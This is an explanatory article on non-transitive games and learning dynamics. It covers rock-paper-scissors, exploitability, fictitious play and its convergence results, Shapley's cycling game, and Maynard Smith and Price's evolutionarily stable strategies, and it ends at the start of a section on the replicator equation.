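# Non-transitive games and cyclic dynamics in self-play learning, from rock-paper-scissors to poker

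## Games in which no strategy is best

In a non-transitive game, strategies can beat each other in a circle: A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Rock-paper-scissors is the familiar example, but such circles also occur in poker and in video games such as StarCraft. Computer scientists care about them because many strong game-playing programs learn by self-play, training against themselves or earlier versions of themselves. Self-play has produced programs that play Go and chess better than any human. In a non-transitive game, though, each version of a program can beat the one before it while none of them becomes hard to beat. The study of learning in such games began in 1951, drew in evolutionary biologists in the 1970s, and now largely concerns neural networks.

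### Rock-paper-scissors and its one equilibrium

In rock-paper-scissors, two players choose at the same moment. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. *The Rock–Paper–Scissors Game* (Zhou, 2016) mentions written evidence that people in Han-dynasty China played it more than two thousand years ago. If the winner of a round gains a point, the loser loses a point and a tie counts as zero, the score of the player who chooses the row is as follows.

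| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The other player's score is always the same number with the sign reversed, which makes this a zero-sum game.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, call a game transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. One trio of strategies that breaks the rule is enough to make a game non-transitive. Here rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, yet rock loses to paper. (Strictly, their definition also covers the milder case in which A and C tie.)

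In rock-paper-scissors, the best action depends on what the opponent does. The best response to a strategy is whichever strategy earns the most against it. For example, paper is the best response to a player who always chooses rock, and scissors is the best response to one who always chooses paper.

A player who always chooses the same action is easy to beat, and the obvious defence is to choose at random. A mixed strategy chooses among the actions with fixed probabilities. The French mathematician Émile Borel introduced the idea in 1921 while studying an extended version of rock-paper-scissors, as Nakayama recounts in *The Dawn of Modern Theory of Games*. Randomising over only two of the three actions isn't enough, because the opponent then has an action that never loses, such as rock against someone who plays only rock and scissors.

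To see what will do, suppose the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$. Rock wins when the opponent shows scissors and loses when the opponent shows paper, so on average it earns

- $s - p$ per round for rock, and by the same reasoning
- $r - s$ for paper
- $p - r$ for scissors.

These three numbers always add up to zero. Either all of them are zero, which happens only when $r = p = s = 1/3$, or at least one is positive and the opponent loses points on average to the corresponding move.

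Rock-paper-scissors has a single Nash equilibrium, in which both players choose each action with probability one third. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. In any equilibrium of this game, neither player can average less than zero, because either could switch to these probabilities and average exactly zero whatever the other does. The players' scores cancel, so both must average exactly zero. If one player used any other probabilities, the other would have an action that averages more than zero and would gain by switching to it, so the strategies would not be an equilibrium.

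Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomize over their actions. The proof maps each set of strategies, one per player, to the best responses against it, and uses a theorem of Kakutani's to show that some set of strategies is among its own best responses. For two-player zero-sum games, Nash's result is equivalent to a theorem John von Neumann published in 1928. Each player's expected score is the same in every equilibrium of such a game. The first player's score is called the value of the game, and it is zero in rock-paper-scissors.

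### Measuring how beatable a strategy is

In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move with probability one third only breaks even on average against a player who always chooses rock, while always choosing paper would win a point every round. But no opponent can do better than break even on average against the one-third strategy. Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this guarantee. It is the amount a best-responding opponent wins against the strategy beyond the game's value. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy has exploitability zero.

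Quanta Magazine's *Why Winning in Rock-Paper-Scissors (and in Life) Isn’t Everything* gives the example of a player who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The formulas above give the opponent 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for rock, 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 for paper, and 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 for scissors. The player's exploitability is therefore 0.25 per round, which the opponent earns by always choosing paper. The column's more cautious reply, paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter each, earns only 1/16. A mixed reply earns a weighted average of what its component actions earn, so it can never do better than the best single action, and comparing the three actions is enough to find the exploitability.

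With two players there are two strategies to assess, and a single figure for the pair is convenient. NashConv is the sum over players of what each could gain by switching to a best response. If both players choose rock half the time and the others a quarter each, each could gain 0.25, and NashConv is 0.5. In a zero-sum game the players' present scores cancel out of the sum, which leaves

$$\text{NashConv}(x, y) = \max_{x'} u(x', y) - \min_{y'} u(x, y'),$$

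where $u$ is the first player's expected score, $x$ and $y$ are the strategies the two players hold, and $x'$ and $y'$ run over the alternatives. The optimisation literature has its own name for this quantity, the duality gap. Half of it is the average exploitability of the two strategies.

Papers use the word "exploitability" inconsistently. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021) uses it for the halved figure. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) and *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) use it for the full sum in the two-player case. Anyone comparing numbers across papers has to check for a factor of two.

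When "beats" is not transitive, counting wins between programs can mislead, because a result against one opponent is a poor guide to results against others. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a toy version of poker. A standard learning program lost 0.72 a game to a strong one, which looks like ordinary weakness. But an opponent playing the best possible strategy against it would have won 2.39 a game, slightly more than the best possible strategy would win against a player who acts at random (2.37).

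Exploitability, too, is an incomplete measure, because it doesn't reflect how hard the winning reply is to find. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, since a perfect opponent beats both every time. Exploitability is also hard to calculate exactly, because the calculation has to go through the whole tree of possible play, and in the larger forms of poker that tree is far too large for any computer to search.

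### Self-play by hand

In the simplest form of self-play, the learner starts with any strategy, finds the best response to it, then finds the best response to that, and so on. Lanctot and colleagues call this iterated best response. At each step, the learner responds only to its latest strategy. Starting from "always rock", seven steps look like this:

| Step | Current strategy | Score against the previous one | Exploitability of the current strategy | Average of all strategies so far (rock, paper, scissors) | Exploitability of the average |
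|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always rock | – | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | always paper | +1 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | always scissors | +1 | 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | always rock | +1 | 1 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 5 | always paper | +1 | 1 | 2/5, 2/5, 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 6 | always scissors | +1 | 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 |
| 7 | always rock | +1 | 1 | 3/7, 2/7, 2/7 | 1/7 |

The fourth strategy is the same as the first. Each new strategy beats the previous one by the largest margin the game allows, so an observer who saw only those results would conclude that the strategies were steadily improving. But the current strategy's exploitability always stays at 1, the worst possible value.

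In some games, every player has a single skill number, and the score is the difference between the two players' numbers. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, write this as $\phi(v, w) = f(v) - f(w)$, where $\phi$ is the score of player $v$ against player $w$ and $f$ is the skill. If version 2 beats version 1 and version 3 beats version 2, then version 3 has the highest number and must also beat version 1, even if the two have never met. Beating the latest version is therefore real progress. Self-play relies on this inference from beating the latest version to beating all the earlier ones. The inference fails in rock-paper-scissors, where paper beats rock and scissors beats paper, but scissors loses to rock.

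When skill is a single number, self-play has another advantage over practice against a fixed opponent. The Elo system, which rates chess players, turns a skill gap $d$ into a winning probability of $1/(1 + e^{-\alpha d})$, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. With $\alpha = 1$, a learner ten points above its opponent wins 99.995% of games, and one more point of skill raises that to 99.998%, a difference too small to learn from. Against an equal, the same extra point raises the winning chance from 50% to 73%. In self-play the opponent is always an equal, which largely explains why the method works so well in chess and Go. Most games, however, combine a skill component with a cyclic one.

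### The current strategy and the average strategy

The last two columns of the table describe a different object from the other columns. The current strategy, which papers often call the last iterate, is the one the learner holds now. The average strategy is the average of all the strategies the learner has played so far. To play the average in rock-paper-scissors, the learner picks one of its past versions at random before each round and plays as that version would have.

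The average strategy converges to the equilibrium, but the current strategy never gets any closer to it. After each full cycle, the average plays each move one third of the time, which is the equilibrium. Partway through a cycle, its exploitability is 1 divided by the number of steps, so the error shrinks as the steps accumulate. Averaging the past strategies of a learner that cycles can therefore produce an unbeatable player.

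This result depends partly on the symmetry of the game. Suppose a win of rock over scissors counts double for both the winner and the loser. The equilibrium is now rock 1/4, paper 1/2 and scissors 1/4, because at those probabilities the payoffs of rock ($2s - p$), paper ($r - s$) and scissors ($p - 2r$) are all zero. The best responses still cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back, with equal time on each, so the average still settles at one third each. Against that average, always choosing rock earns 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of a point per round, however long the learner continues. In general, averaging helps only if the learning rule plays the strategies in their equilibrium proportions.

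Whether play cycles also depends on the learning rule. Non-transitivity is a property of the payoff table, and the same table can produce cycles under one rule and a steady approach to equilibrium under another. Zhou explains that every action in rock-paper-scissors earns the same against an opponent who plays each one a third of the time, so a player at equilibrium has no reason to stay exactly there, and whether a small drift dies out or grows depends on how the players adjust.

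A player can respond to the average of all the opponent's past strategies instead of only the latest one. Brown proposed this rule, called fictitious play, in 1951. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the exploitability of the resulting average strategy shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds, a bound that *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) credits to earlier work.

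Other changes act on the current strategy itself. In gradient self-play, each player adjusts its probabilities slightly at every step to raise its own score. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) describes how, in zero-sum games, the current strategy then circles the equilibrium without approaching it, while the average over time converges. In an "optimistic" step, the player doubles the newest gradient (the direction of improvement) and subtracts the previous one, which amounts to guessing that the opponent will keep moving the same way. In a suitable form, this rule makes the current strategy itself converge to equilibrium. Adding a pull towards a reference strategy can have a similar effect, although a fixed reference draws the learner to a point slightly away from the true equilibrium unless the pull fades over time.

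## Fictitious play and Shapley's cycle, from 1951

George W. Brown first described fictitious play in a 1949 report for the RAND Corporation and published it in 1951. In every round, each player treats the frequencies of the opponent's past actions as a mixed strategy and plays a best response to it. Each player picks a single action per round, so the frequencies of those actions are the player's average strategy. The question is whether the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium.

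Brown wanted a computer algorithm for solving zero-sum games. Linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under constraints, solves them efficiently, but *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) points out that it doesn't resemble the way players make decisions. Fictitious play does, at least a little, since a player needs to know only their own payoffs and what the opponent has done.

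Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, notes that Brown's players took turns updating, so one of them had already seen the other's latest move. Later work nearly always has both players update simultaneously. The difference can change the outcome. Suppose two players each choose between two meeting places and want only to meet. If they start in different places and update simultaneously, both switch and miss each other again, whereas players who take turns meet at once. In zero-sum games, the basic convergence result covers both versions.

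### Sixteen rounds of rock-paper-scissors

Both players start with rock and break ties in favour of rock over paper and paper over scissors. They see the same counts and follow the same rule, so they always choose the same action and every round is a draw. The fourth column below gives the total each action would have scored against the opponent's moves so far. Rock's total, for instance, is the number of scissors minus the number of papers. Each player next chooses the action with the highest total, and the exploitability of the frequencies is that total divided by the number of rounds.

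| Round | Both choose | Counts (rock, paper, scissors) | Totals (rock, paper, scissors) | Exploitability of the frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −1 | 1 |
| 2 | paper | 1, 1, 0 | −1, 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | paper | 1, 2, 0 | −2, 1, 1 | 1/3 |
| 4 | paper | 1, 3, 0 | −3, 1, 2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | scissors | 1, 3, 1 | −2, 0, 2 | 2/5 |
| 6 | scissors | 1, 3, 2 | −1, −1, 2 | 1/3 |
| 7 | scissors | 1, 3, 3 | 0, −2, 2 | 2/7 |
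| 8 | scissors | 1, 3, 4 | 1, −3, 2 | 1/4 |
| 9 | scissors | 1, 3, 5 | 2, −4, 2 | 2/9 |
| 10 | rock | 2, 3, 5 | 2, −3, 1 | 1/5 |
| 11 | rock | 3, 3, 5 | 2, −2, 0 | 2/11 |
| 12 | rock | 4, 3, 5 | 2, −1, −1 | 1/6 |
| 13 | rock | 5, 3, 5 | 2, 0, −2 | 2/13 |
| 14 | rock | 6, 3, 5 | 2, 1, −3 | 1/7 |
| 15 | rock | 7, 3, 5 | 2, 2, −4 | 2/15 |
| 16 | rock | 8, 3, 5 | 2, 3, −5 | 3/16 |

The players still go from rock to paper to scissors and back, but they stay on each action longer than on the one before. The runs last 1, 3, 5, 7 rounds and so on, and Wang (2025) gives this pattern for all rounds in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*. The first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2$, so the $n$th run ends at round $n^2$.

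The totals explain why the runs get longer. During a run of rock, rock's total doesn't change, because rock ties with rock. Paper's total rises by one each round and scissors' total falls by one. The run ends when paper overtakes rock. The three totals always add to zero, so if rock and scissors are both near $H$ when the run begins, paper is near $-2H$ and has to climb about $3H$. $H$ rises by two over every three runs, so each run is about two rounds longer than the last.

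After $n$ runs the highest total is about $2n/3$ and the number of rounds $t$ is $n^2$. The exploitability of the frequencies is therefore about

$$\frac{2n/3}{n^2} = \frac{2}{3n} = \frac{2}{3\sqrt{t}}.$$

At round 900 the counts are 280, 300 and 320, and the exploitability is 1/45. Halving the exploitability takes four times as many rounds. The frequencies follow the same scaling, since a run of about $2\sqrt{t}$ rounds out of $t$ can shift them by only about $2/\sqrt{t}$.

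The current strategy does not improve. At round 900 the players are about to choose rock 61 times in a row, and an opponent who knew the rule could win every one of those rounds.

Unlike iterated best response, fictitious play also works when rock's win over scissors counts double. With the same start and tie rule, the counts after 72 rounds are 15 for rock, 36 for paper and 21 for scissors. Paper has exactly its equilibrium share of one half, and exploitability is down to 1/12 and still falling.

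### Robinson's theorem

Brown conjectured that fictitious play works in every two-player zero-sum game, and Robinson proved it in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (1951). If both players follow the method, the NashConv of their average strategies tends to zero, whatever they choose first and however they break ties.

Robinson's proof uses the quantity $G(t)$, which is the NashConv of the average strategies after $t$ rounds multiplied by $t$. In rock-paper-scissors, $G(t)$ is twice the highest total, so it equals 2, 4, 4 and 6 at the ends of the first four runs. $G$ may keep growing forever, but Robinson had to show that it grows more slowly than $t$.

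Robinson's proof is by induction on the size of the game. If each player has only one action, $G$ is always zero. For a larger game, suppose the theorem holds for every game obtained by deleting some of its rows or columns. Then for any $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a block length $B$ such that, in all these smaller games, $G$ grows by less than $\varepsilon B/2$ over $B$ rounds, whatever the totals at the start. Robinson divides play of the larger game into blocks of $B$ rounds and checks which actions were a best response at some point in each block.

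- If some action never was, nobody chose it. The players were in effect playing one of the smaller games, and $G$ grew by less than $\varepsilon B/2$.
- If every action was a best response at some moment, each one had the best total of its player's actions within the last $B$ rounds. A total can change by at most $a$ per round, where $a$ is the largest payoff in the table, so the totals can't have drifted far apart since. It follows that $G$ is at most $4aB$ at the end of the block, no matter how long the players have been at it.

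So look for the most recent block in which every action had its moment. At its end $G$ is at most $4aB$, and from then on it grows by less than $\varepsilon/2$ per round. After $t$ rounds $G$ is below $4aB + \varepsilon t/2$, and once $t$ reaches $8aB/\varepsilon$ this is no more than $\varepsilon t$, which means that NashConv is below $\varepsilon$. (If no such block exists, the same sum works with the starting value of $G$ in place of $4aB$.)

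The proof also bounds the speed of convergence, but the bound is weak. The block length for one game is the waiting time for a slightly smaller game, and each extra row or column multiplies the wait by a factor of order $1/\varepsilon$. In a game with $m$ actions for one player and $n$ for the other, the guaranteed error after $t$ rounds is of order $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$. For rock-paper-scissors that is $t^{-1/4}$, so halving the error could take 16 times as many rounds, though it actually takes four times as many. With ten actions each, the guarantee is $t^{-1/18}$, and halving the error could take about 262,000 times as many rounds.

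### Shapley's game

The theorem covers only games in which the players' interests are exactly opposed. Lloyd Shapley showed what can happen in other games, using one that looks a lot like rock-paper-scissors. In *Fictitious play in 3 × 3 games*, van Strien and Sparrow (2011) describe it as a game in which one player wants to copy the other, and the other wants to be one step ahead. Shapley numbered the actions, but they can be called rock, paper and scissors. The first player, who chooses the row, scores a point for matching the second player's action. The second player scores a point for playing the action that beats the first player's. Each cell gives the first player's score and then the second's.

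| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Paper** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Scissors** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

The two players' scores add up to one in six cells and to zero in the other three, so the game is not zero-sum. In its only equilibrium, both players choose each action a third of the time. Shapley (1964) found in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* that under fictitious play, the frequencies circle this equilibrium and always stay some distance away from it.

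In fictitious play of this game, the first player always chooses the action the second player has chosen most often, and the second player always chooses the action that beats the first player's most frequent one. If both start with rock, and a player changes action only when another becomes strictly better, the first twelve runs are as follows.

| Run | First player, second player | Rounds in the run | Rounds so far | First player's frequencies (rock, paper, scissors) |
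|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock, rock | 1 | 1 | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 2 | rock, paper | 2 | 3 | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 3 | paper, paper | 4 | 7 | 43%, 57%, 0% |
| 4 | paper, scissors | 7 | 14 | 21%, 79%, 0% |
| 5 | scissors, scissors | 12 | 26 | 12%, 42%, 46% |
| 6 | scissors, rock | 19 | 45 | 7%, 24%, 69% |
| 7 | rock, rock | 29 | 74 | 43%, 15%, 42% |
| 8 | rock, paper | 44 | 118 | 64%, 9%, 26% |
| 9 | paper, paper | 66 | 184 | 41%, 42%, 17% |
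| 10 | paper, scissors | 98 | 282 | 27%, 62%, 11% |
| 11 | scissors, scissors | 145 | 427 | 18%, 41%, 41% |
| 12 | scissors, rock | 214 | 641 | 12%, 27%, 61% |

The players repeat a cycle of six steps. When they match, the second player eventually switches to the next action, the first player eventually follows, and they match again.

To see why the runs grow so fast, take run 6, in which the first player sticks to scissors until the second player's rocks outnumber the second player's scissors. The second player has just spent run 5 adding 12 scissors. Before that, in run 4, scissors had only just overtaken paper. And paper stood ahead of rock mainly because of the 4 papers from run 3. Rock has to make up all of this, plus three rounds because an action must get strictly ahead before anyone switches, and 12 + 4 + 3 is 19. From the fifth run on, the lengths $r_n$ obey

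$$r_n = r_{n-1} + r_{n-3} + 3.$$

Such a sequence grows geometrically. The ratio of each run's length to the previous one's approaches $\theta \approx 1.466$, the real solution of $\theta^3 = \theta^2 + 1$, so each lap of six runs ends up nearly ten times as long as the last.

The frequencies never settle because the runs grow geometrically. In rock-paper-scissors, the $n$th run takes up about $2/n$ of all the rounds so far. This share shrinks to zero, so each run changes the frequencies less than the one before. In Shapley's game, the latest run always takes up about 32% of all the rounds so far, so each run keeps changing the frequencies by a large amount. Eventually, the frequency of each of the first player's actions keeps moving between roughly 13% and 59%.

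On the cycle, the players never land in the three cells where both get nothing, so together they score one point every round. At the equilibrium, they would average two thirds of a point between them.

Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, write that Shapley's result overturned a widespread belief that learning was the natural justification for expecting players to reach a Nash equilibrium. Shapley defined the game by which payoffs are larger than which, and changing the numbers while keeping that order doesn't restore convergence. Mathematicians have since proved that cycles of this kind are stable under other learning rules too. Krishna and Sjöström (1998), in *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play*, showed that in games that are not zero-sum, fictitious play in general can't converge by cycling to a mixed equilibrium in which both players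 use more than two actions. This result doesn't apply to rock-paper-scissors, which is zero-sum.

J. S. Jordan found an even smaller example in 1993, with three players who each choose heads or tails. The first player wants to match the second, the second wants to match the third, and the third wants to differ from the first. If all three show heads, the third player switches to tails, then the second follows, then the first. Now all three show tails, and the third player wants to switch again. This cycle also has six steps, and Biggar and Papadimitriou note that fictitious play converges to it rather than to the game's only equilibrium, where each player tosses a fair coin. Two of the three players are satisfied at every step of the cycle, compared with an average of one and a half at the equilibrium.

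In Shapley's game the runs lengthen because players weigh all past rounds equally, so each new run has to outweigh a longer history. Hopkins and colleagues (2008) studied players who give more weight to recent rounds and randomise a little. In many games with an unstable equilibrium, the time average of these players' actions converges even though their beliefs about each other keep cycling. The limit is the average position on a cycle related to Shapley's, which isn't in general the Nash equilibrium. In some games the limit is close enough to be mistaken for the equilibrium, and in others it is far away.

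### Karlin's conjecture

For zero-sum games, the remaining question was how fast fictitious play converges. Robinson's proof guarantees only very slow convergence, and play in rock-paper-scissors converges much faster than that. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the error shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{t}$ in every zero-sum game.

There were good reasons to believe it. Christopher Harris showed in 1998 that the error shrinks even faster, like $1/t$, if time flows continuously instead of in rounds. Close relatives of fictitious play also achieve $1/\sqrt{t}$. In one of them, smooth fictitious play, each player randomises, choosing each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its average score against the opponent's record. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, both average strategies come within $\varepsilon$ of equilibrium after a number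 of rounds of order $\log(m+n)/\varepsilon^2$, for any zero-sum game with payoffs between −1 and 1. Smoothing helps because a player following the original rule never chooses an action whose total is even slightly below the best.

The strong form of the conjecture, which lets the players break ties in any way, stood for 55 years until Daskalakis and Pan disproved it in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014). In their game, each player names a number from 1 to $n$, and the first player wins one point from the second if the numbers match. Under the worst tie-breaking, the error shrinks only like $t^{-1/n}$. With two numbers, picking the option that makes the gap widest at every tie gives an error of order $1/\sqrt{t}$. With three numbers, play can repeatedly reach a position where two of the actions are tied for both players, who then play the slow two-number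 game for a long stretch. The four-number game contains long stretches of the three-number game in the same way, and so on.

Daskalakis and Pan thought this cast doubt on fictitious play as an explanation of how real players reach an equilibrium. But the example depends entirely on ties. In their own simulations, the same game with random tie-breaking seemed to converge at the $1/\sqrt{t}$ rate, as did games with random payoffs. In 2021 Jacob Abernethy, Kevin Lai and Andre Wibisono proved the $1/\sqrt{t}$ rate for this game when each player always breaks ties in the same fixed order. A weaker form of the conjecture, for fixed tie rules or for games where no ties arise, was still open.

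Wang refuted that as well, in 2025, with a game of ten actions per player. Nine of the actions form three blocks, each a copy of rock-paper-scissors. Actions in different blocks also earn small payoffs against each other, at most a twelfth of a point. While both players are in block 1, these payoffs slowly raise the totals of block 2 and lower those of block 3. When block 2 catches up, the players move there, later to block 3, and then back to block 1. The tenth action is used only in the first round, to give the others the head starts that the construction needs. No ties occur after that, so the result doesn't depend on a tie-breaking rule.

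Convergence is slow because the blocks undo each other's progress. Whenever the players arrive in a block, its three totals are related to one another as they would be at a much earlier stage of ordinary rock-paper-scissors. The first visit lasts 1,362 rounds and the second 2,282, and in the long run the length of the $k$th visit is proportional to $k^2$. In rock-paper-scissors, the highest total rises by an amount proportional to $k$ over $k^2$ rounds, and the same happens on each visit. After $k$ visits, the number of rounds is of order $k^3$ and the highest total is of order $k^2$. The error is the highest total divided by the number of rounds, so it is of order $1/k$, or $t^{-1/3}$ after $t$ rounds, and halving it takes eight times as many rounds.

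In November 2026, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono showed that no single polynomial rate of convergence holds for games of every size. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* gives, for every whole number $k \ge 2$, a game with $(k+1)^2 - 5$ actions per player in which the error shrinks like $t^{-1/k}$. Again, there are no ties apart from a prescribed first move.

| $k$ | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
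|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per player | 4 | 11 | 20 | 31 | 76 |
| Error after $t$ rounds | $t^{-1/2}$ | $t^{-1/3}$ | $t^{-1/4}$ | $t^{-1/5}$ | $t^{-1/8}$ |
| Extra rounds needed to halve the error | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times | 32 times | 256 times |

The family starts with rock-paper-scissors plus one opening action. Each later game contains one copy of the previous game and $2k+3$ new actions. The players follow the old game for a long stretch, which ends when one of the new actions becomes the best response. They then play the other new actions in turn, and the payoffs raise the old game's totals and return them to their earlier relative positions. The players then go through a similar but longer stretch. The mathematicians worked out the construction with help from ChatGPT and Gemini, and the proof checker Lean has verified a version of the proof.

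Therefore, no single power of $t$ bounds the error in all zero-sum games, even without ties. These games were specially constructed, however, and give no reason to expect slow convergence in ordinary games. Nobody has yet found a general description of the games that do obey Karlin's rate. A gap also remains between the slowest known examples and the guarantee from Robinson's proof. When each player has $n$ actions, the exponent is close to $1/\sqrt{n}$ in the new examples and $1/(2n-2)$ in the guarantee.

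Small changes to the rule may avoid the problem. In ordinary fictitious play, the newest action always enters the average with weight $1/t$. Markakis and Santorinaios (2026), in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, instead choose the weight that minimizes NashConv at each step. The purely greedy version can get stuck. In rock-paper-scissors, it moves from all rock to one third rock and two thirds paper, where paper and scissors tie as best responses. If a player breaks the tie towards paper, adding more paper increases NashConv, so the best weight is zero from then on. Requiring a small minimum weight prevents this, and the error then shrinks like $1/t$, although the constant depends on the game and can be large.

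### Reaching equilibrium without settling on one

Robinson proved that the exploitability of the average strategies goes to zero, but if a game has many equilibria, her theorem doesn't guarantee that the averages converge to a single one. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, shows that in some games they can't. The simplest example has two actions for the first player and three for the second, and its payoffs are what the second player pays the first.

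| | Left | Right | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

The second player's only equilibrium strategy is to always choose Safe. The first player has many equilibrium strategies, since choosing Top with any probability between 1/4 and 3/4 guarantees a quarter of a point.

Suppose the first player's record so far is inside that range and Top has the higher total. The second player answers with Safe, which gives Top and Bottom the same payoff, so Top stays ahead and the first player keeps choosing it. The frequency of Top rises until it passes 3/4, the top of the range. The second player then expects to lose less with Right than with Safe and switches to Right, which adds a point to Bottom's total each round. Once Bottom is ahead, the first player switches to it, the frequency of Top starts to fall, and the second player soon goes back to Safe. The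 frequency keeps falling until it drops below 1/4. Getting from 3/4 down to 1/4 takes about twice as many rounds as the players have played up to that point, so the swings get longer but never smaller.

Moon proves that the same happens under every tie-breaking rule if the player starts without prior beliefs and the game meets two conditions. The player's equilibrium strategies must fill a region of the possible mixed strategies, and they must all use every action. The theorem excludes actions that are strictly worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does. The exploitability of the frequencies still goes to zero, so the swings harm the player less and less. But the player can't decide when to stop by waiting for the frequencies to settle, because they never do.

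Games with payoffs drawn at random from a continuous range almost always have just one equilibrium, which rules the problem out. It arises in games whose payoffs come from a small set of round numbers. When the equilibria form only a line segment, the outcome is less clear. In Moon's simulations of one such game, some runs seemed to settle near the middle of the segment, while others were still drifting along it after 10,000 rounds.

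## Cycles in evolving populations, from 1973

Players who follow fictitious play have to remember what their opponents did and work out the best reply. In the 1970s, biologists developed a version of game theory without this requirement, in which a strategy is an inherited way of behaving and payoffs measure reproductive success. Strategies with higher payoffs become more common, which changes the payoffs of every strategy. In a non-transitive game, the mix of strategies in a population can therefore cycle even if no individual learns anything.

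### The evolutionarily stable strategy

The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price wanted to explain why animals of the same species so rarely fight to the death. *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973) mentions male snakes that wrestle without using their fangs, and Arabian oryx whose horns point so far backwards that males have to kneel to fight. The usual explanation was that restraint helps the species survive. Maynard Smith and Price doubted that selection between groups could account for so many cases, and asked whether restraint could benefit the individual.

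They programmed five ways of fighting and simulated 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen possible pairings. The animals take turns to use a harmless tactic, use a dangerous one or retreat. A dangerous move seriously injures the opponent one time in ten. An animal gains 60 points for winning, and loses 100 for a serious injury and 2 for a scratch. Animals that avoid serious injury also gain up to 20 points for the time saved by a short contest. Hawk always uses dangerous tactics, while Mouse never uses them and runs away when its opponent does. Retaliator fights harmlessly but strikes back if the opponent turns dangerous. The table gives the average payoff to the strategy in each row.

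| | against Mouse | against Hawk | against Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mouse** | 29.0 | 19.5 | 29.0 |
| **Hawk** | 80.0 | −19.5 | −18.1 |
| **Retaliator** | 29.0 | −22.3 | 29.0 |

Each column shows what each strategy earns when nearly every opponent is of one type. When nearly everyone is a Hawk, a Mouse earns 19.5 while each Hawk loses 19.5, so Mice spread. When nearly everyone is a Mouse, a Hawk earns 80 while each Mouse earns 29, so Hawks spread. When nearly everyone is a Retaliator, no one earns more than the Retaliators do.

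Maynard Smith and Price introduced the term "evolutionarily stable strategy" for one that, once most of the population has adopted it, no rare newcomer can displace. Let $u(x, y)$ be the average payoff of strategy $x$ against strategy $y$. Strategy $I$ is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy $J$, either

- $u(I, I) > u(J, I)$, or
- $u(I, I) = u(J, I)$ and $u(I, J) > u(J, J)$.

An evolutionarily stable strategy is thus always a best response to itself, so it is a Nash equilibrium when both players use it. The definition adds a condition for newcomers that do exactly as well against the residents as the residents do against each other. Such newcomers could become common by chance and then often meet each other, so the residents must do better against newcomers than newcomers do against each other.

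Retaliator narrowly fails this test, although Maynard Smith and Price count it as stable. Mice and Retaliators both earn 29 against either type, so Mice can drift into the population. A variant of Retaliator that occasionally tries a dangerous move, and keeps it up if the opponent doesn't strike back, earns 56.7 against Mice and 26.9 against Retaliators. Once Mice make up more than 7% of the population, this variant earns more than Retaliator and takes over.

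The 1973 paper also contains a game in which the best waiting time cycles. Two animals that can't hurt each other compete for a prize worth $v$, and the one prepared to wait longer gets it. Waiting costs each of them one point per unit of time until one gives up. If everyone is prepared to wait for a time $m$, a newcomer who waits slightly longer wins every contest, so waiting times increase. Once $m$ exceeds $v$, giving up immediately is better than winning. If everyone gives up immediately, waiting a moment is enough to win, so waiting times rise again.

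No fixed waiting time is stable, but drawing the waiting time at random from the density $\frac{1}{v}e^{-x/v}$ is. Against an opponent who does this, waiting a short extra time $\delta$ lowers an animal's payoff by $\delta$ but gives it a probability $\delta/v$ of winning the prize, which is worth $v$. The expected gain is also $\delta$, so every waiting time has the same expected payoff. Maynard Smith and Price point out that the population can reach this distribution in two ways. Each animal can vary its waiting time from contest to contest, or different animals can have different fixed waiting times in the right proportions. In the second case, the population as a whole plays the mixed strategy.

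### The replicator equation

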